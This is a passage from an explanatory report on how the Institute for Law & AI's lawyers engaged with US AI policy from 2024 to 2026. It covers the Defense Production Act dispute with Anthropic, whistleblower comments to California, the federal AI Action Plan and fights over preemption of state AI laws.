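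In February 2026 the Trump administration's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened a much more forceful use of the Act. He told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he might invoke it unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. LawAI republished Alan Rozenshtein's Lawfare commentary on the dispute.

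*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the power to gather information, in Title VII of the Act, from the power to compel companies, in Title I. Biden's reporting requirements used Title VII. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders first and, more controversially, make a company accept contracts or control how it distributes its products. The government has routinely used the priority power but has hardly used the power to allocate goods since the Korean War.

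According to Rozenshtein, the Act does not clearly let the government demand something a company does not make, so much depends on whether it is asking for an existing product or a new one. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the allocation power's broad wording arguably favored the government, while Bullock, whom he quotes, thought neither side's case was "a slam dunk". An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would look much more like a demand for a new product and raise free-speech questions that no court has settled.

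Rozenshtein argues that Biden's reporting requirements make it harder for a developer to claim that the Act does not apply to AI at all, though they do not make every demand lawful. This lends some support to the libertarian objection of 2024, at least as a matter of policy, because a modest use of the Act can make later, harsher uses seem more normal. But the legal connection is weak. Title I has its own wording and conditions, and Hegseth could have made the same threat even if Biden had never asked developers for a report.

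### Is section 705 still in force?

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four exempt provisions, which do not include section 705. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that the Act lapsed from October to November 2025. Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, and in December 2025 extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the 2026 update of *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

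Congress has probably extended the Act again since, but the evidence is indirect. In November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations, which Newsroom America lists under the Defense Production Act. In December the Interior Department issued a rule on priority orders for energy, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Companies must generally accept such orders, and willful violations are a crime. The department would have had little reason to issue the rule if the Act's main powers had expired in September.

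The 2026 House proposal would renew the Act until September 2031 and widen its definition of national defense, with more emphasis on public health. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes the "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that administrations of both parties have used to subsidize favored industries. The legal case for AI reporting also relies on a broad definition, so widening it would strengthen that case.

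## The 2025 request for ideas for the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration let the reporting rule lapse. Its first consultation on AI was much broader. On February 6, 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. No response from LawAI has turned up among the 10,068 that the government published, and the institute may not have sent one. Its lawyers published on several of the plan's subjects, especially preemption, which has become the main dispute in federal AI policy.

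### What OSTP asked

Executive Order 14179, which required the plan, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, as quoted in *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In its request, OSTP also wanted the plan to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation, according to *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), the page where NITRD, a federal research-coordination office, posted the responses. Respondents could still propose new duties for developers, but they would have to show that the burden was necessary.

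OSTP listed about twenty topics, from chips and data centers to export controls, and encouraged people to suggest concrete policy actions on any of them, whereas the NTIA had asked dozens of specific questions about open-weight models. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told potential commenters in its *Request for Information* (2025) that each could send one response of up to 15 pages by March 15. Respondents also agreed that the government could reuse their ideas "without attribution", a condition that appears in the filing from AI 2030 (2025), a network of AI professionals.

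The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the responses for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). About 93 percent came from individuals, most of whom wrote a few hostile lines rather than policy proposals. About 95 percent of the individual responses concerned copyright. IFP picked out 721 submissions from organizations as the likeliest to contain substantive ideas and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them, an average of about 6.6 each.

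LawAI does not appear to have responded to the request. Its annual report for 2025 describes the feedback it gave a California state working group that April and its briefings for congressional staff, but mentions no response to the White House, and no post on its blog from that spring announces one. LawAI would probably have reported advice to the president's science office too, though it could have filed a response without publicizing it.

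### What two LawAI lawyers told California

The closest thing to a filing from those months went to California's state government. A working group published a draft report on frontier AI policy on March 18, 2025, at Governor Gavin Newsom's request. Three weeks later, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commented on the draft's section about whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing or danger.

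Bullock and Arnold objected mainly to a phrase in the draft suggesting that the law should protect an employee who reports a lawful but dangerous act only if the act violates company policy. Suppose two developers each keep training a model after it shows an ability to help make weapons. One has a written policy to stop in that situation, and the other has no policy. Under the draft's apparent test, only employees of the first company would be protected if they reported this. They warned that this would discourage companies from adopting strong safety policies.

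They proposed the test in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects a government employee who "reasonably believes" that a disclosure shows a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They also pointed out that the draft had overlooked section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which already protects employees who report violations of the law. A new statute for AI workers would therefore add little unless it covered dangers that were not illegal.

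Their third recommendation was a secure government office or hotline to receive the reports. Without one, an official might receive an alarming disclosure and not know whom to tell or how to protect the trade secrets in it. The office or hotline may matter more than the exact legal test, because protecting an employee from dismissal does little for public safety if nobody acts on the warning.

California enacted an AI safety law, SB 53, that September. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, and it does not require a breach of company policy. The bill referred to "critical risks" when Bullock and Arnold wrote. The final wording is very close to what they suggested, but they had recommended it because it was common in existing law, so the legislature could have taken it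 from the same statutes without reading their comments.

These comments also show how hard it can be to tell a staff opinion from an institutional position. LawAI's website lists them under "LawAI's comments", and the institute wrote in its annual report that "we submitted feedback". But they carry the same disclaimer as Weil and Arnold's comments on liability, that the opinions are the authors' own. The disclaimer should take precedence, so the recommendations belong to the people who signed them, even though LawAI organized and publicized the work. An institutional filing would name LawAI as the commenter and commit it to the contents.

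It is also hard to tell whether the change of administration affected what LawAI's lawyers emphasized. Bullock and Arnold called whistleblower protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions", which would have suited OSTP's request, but they were writing to a group appointed by a Democratic governor. Their purpose was also much the same as the one Bullock had seen in the Commerce Department's reporting rule, to get information about dangerous AI to officials, though now from a company's employees instead of the company itself.

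### The July 2025 plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan has no force of law and gives officials no new powers, according to the IAPP analysis. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils “AI Action Plan”* (2025) describes the plan as generally promising loose regulation of AI.

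Even so, the plan supported some safety work. It called for research on making AI systems easier to understand and control, for better responses to AI incidents, and for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models for national security risks. The table compares the plan with arguments that LawAI's staff had already published but had not addressed to the White House.

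| Earlier argument | In the Action Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports from developers would help officials understand AI risks (Bullock, 2024) | CAISI to test models in partnership with developers, with no duty to report | Partly adopted |
| The law should protect employees who disclose serious dangers, even if no one has broken a rule (Bullock and Arnold) | No proposal on whistleblowers | Absent |
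| Government should have a secure channel for such disclosures (Bullock and Arnold) | A center for sharing AI security threats, aimed at critical infrastructure | Absent |
| Some highly capable models may be too risky to open-source at first (Seger and colleagues, 2023, with two LawAI co-authors) | Support for open-source and open-weight models | Largely contradicted |

Even the partial match on information is weak evidence that anyone at LawAI influenced the plan. IFP counted 605 recommendations about gathering evidence of AI risks, and requests for a well-funded federal testing center were a common theme. Suppose officials had a 90% chance of including model testing without listening to a particular group, and a 100% chance if they listened. Finding model testing in the plan would then multiply the odds that they listened by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. For an unusual proposal that had only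 a 5% chance of being included without listening to the group, the same match would multiply the odds by 20.

An unusual proposal or distinctive phrase would therefore be better evidence than a popular recommendation, and an account from someone who helped draft the plan would be better still. OSTP had no obligation to credit anyone.

The plan also overlaps with a LawAI report that came out too late to influence it. In the plan, the White House told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. Three months later, LawAI published the report, which covers bringing technical experts into government during AI-related national security crises.

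CAISI has evaluated Chinese models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to assess the cyber capabilities of another, Kimi K3, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The Wilson Center could not tell from the public record how agencies were using the results to buy AI systems or protect critical infrastructure. This gap matters because the NTIA's case for monitoring depended on officials acting on what they learned.

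### Preemption

The plan also addressed state AI laws, which Congress had just fought over. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them in a large budget bill. Such bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy aims. LawAI published commentary arguing that the ban raised significant problems under this rule. Its lawyers also briefed congressional staff on what the proposal meant for federal broadband grants and what lawsuits states might face.

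The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, eventually allowed a version of the ban that applied to states accepting new broadband money. The procedural objection had forced the sponsors to narrow the ban but did not stop it. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Three weeks later, the White House took a more indirect approach in the Action Plan. As the legal technology company Darrow explains, agencies with discretionary AI grants were to consider a state's AI laws when awarding money, and the Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether those laws interfered with its work. The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it did not define the term.

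President Trump went further in an executive order of December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Bullock had analyzed a leaked draft of the order in November. According to LawAI, he doubted the task force's legal grounds and raised concerns about the grant restrictions.

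Both doubts are well founded. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. Preemption must come from the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes, and Congress had passed no general AI law. The administration could argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law on pork sales, even though producers in other states bore most of the cost. States must be able to see the conditions on federal grants when they accept the money, and an agency generally can't add conditions that Congress has not authorized.

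The Institute for Law & AI's publication list includes three more pieces by Bullock on the subject from December. One covers the obstacles to carrying out the final order, and another covers "generally applicable" laws, which preemption proposals often exempt. An ordinary fraud statute is clearly generally applicable because it applies whether or not the fraudster uses AI, but a civil rights law that a state has amended to mention algorithms is harder to classify.

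The third, *AI Federalism*, argued that Congress should instead proceed gradually, preempting narrow categories of state law in exchange for substantive federal AI policy. This would avoid a period in which neither the states nor the federal government regulated a serious risk, but companies would have to comply with differing state laws for longer.

The administration's lawsuits have had some success. By June 2026 a court had blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI law in a case that Elon Musk's company xAI brought with the Justice Department's support, and state legislators were replacing the law with a narrower one. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, still thought litigation was too slow, because each suit can challenge only one law and the government would find it harder to sue without a private plaintiff. In March the White House had asked Congress to act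 instead, in a National Policy Framework.

On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined transparency and audit provisions with preemption, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The preemption would last three years and focus on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also included a voluntary federal program for testing models.

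Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because its preemption of state laws was too sweeping. The preemption clause was temporary and limited to model development, but it could still suspend the state laws that matter most to him, because those that deal most directly with catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, regulate frontier model developers. This is consistent with the exchange he had proposed in December, and he wanted Congress to fix the bill rather than abandon it. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

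### Later federal consultations

The Action Plan's first recommendation was another consultation, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules* (2025). On September 26, OSTP (2025) asked which federal rules and procedures "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI, with answers due October 27. LawAI lists no response. The question did not suit its US team, which mostly studies what powers and information regulators lack, though a lawyer could have used it to point out where unclear rules slow useful AI.

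LawAI's publication lists for 2026 likewise show no comment to a federal agency through November, though they may not include every filing. The institute has contributed to federal work in other ways. In April 2026 it announced that Arnold had taken part in a panel on AI and privacy held by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. It also drafts model legislation and reviews proposed policy for state and federal legislatures. After two years of reversals in federal AI policy, working on legislation was probably a better use of a small legal team's time than commenting to agencies.
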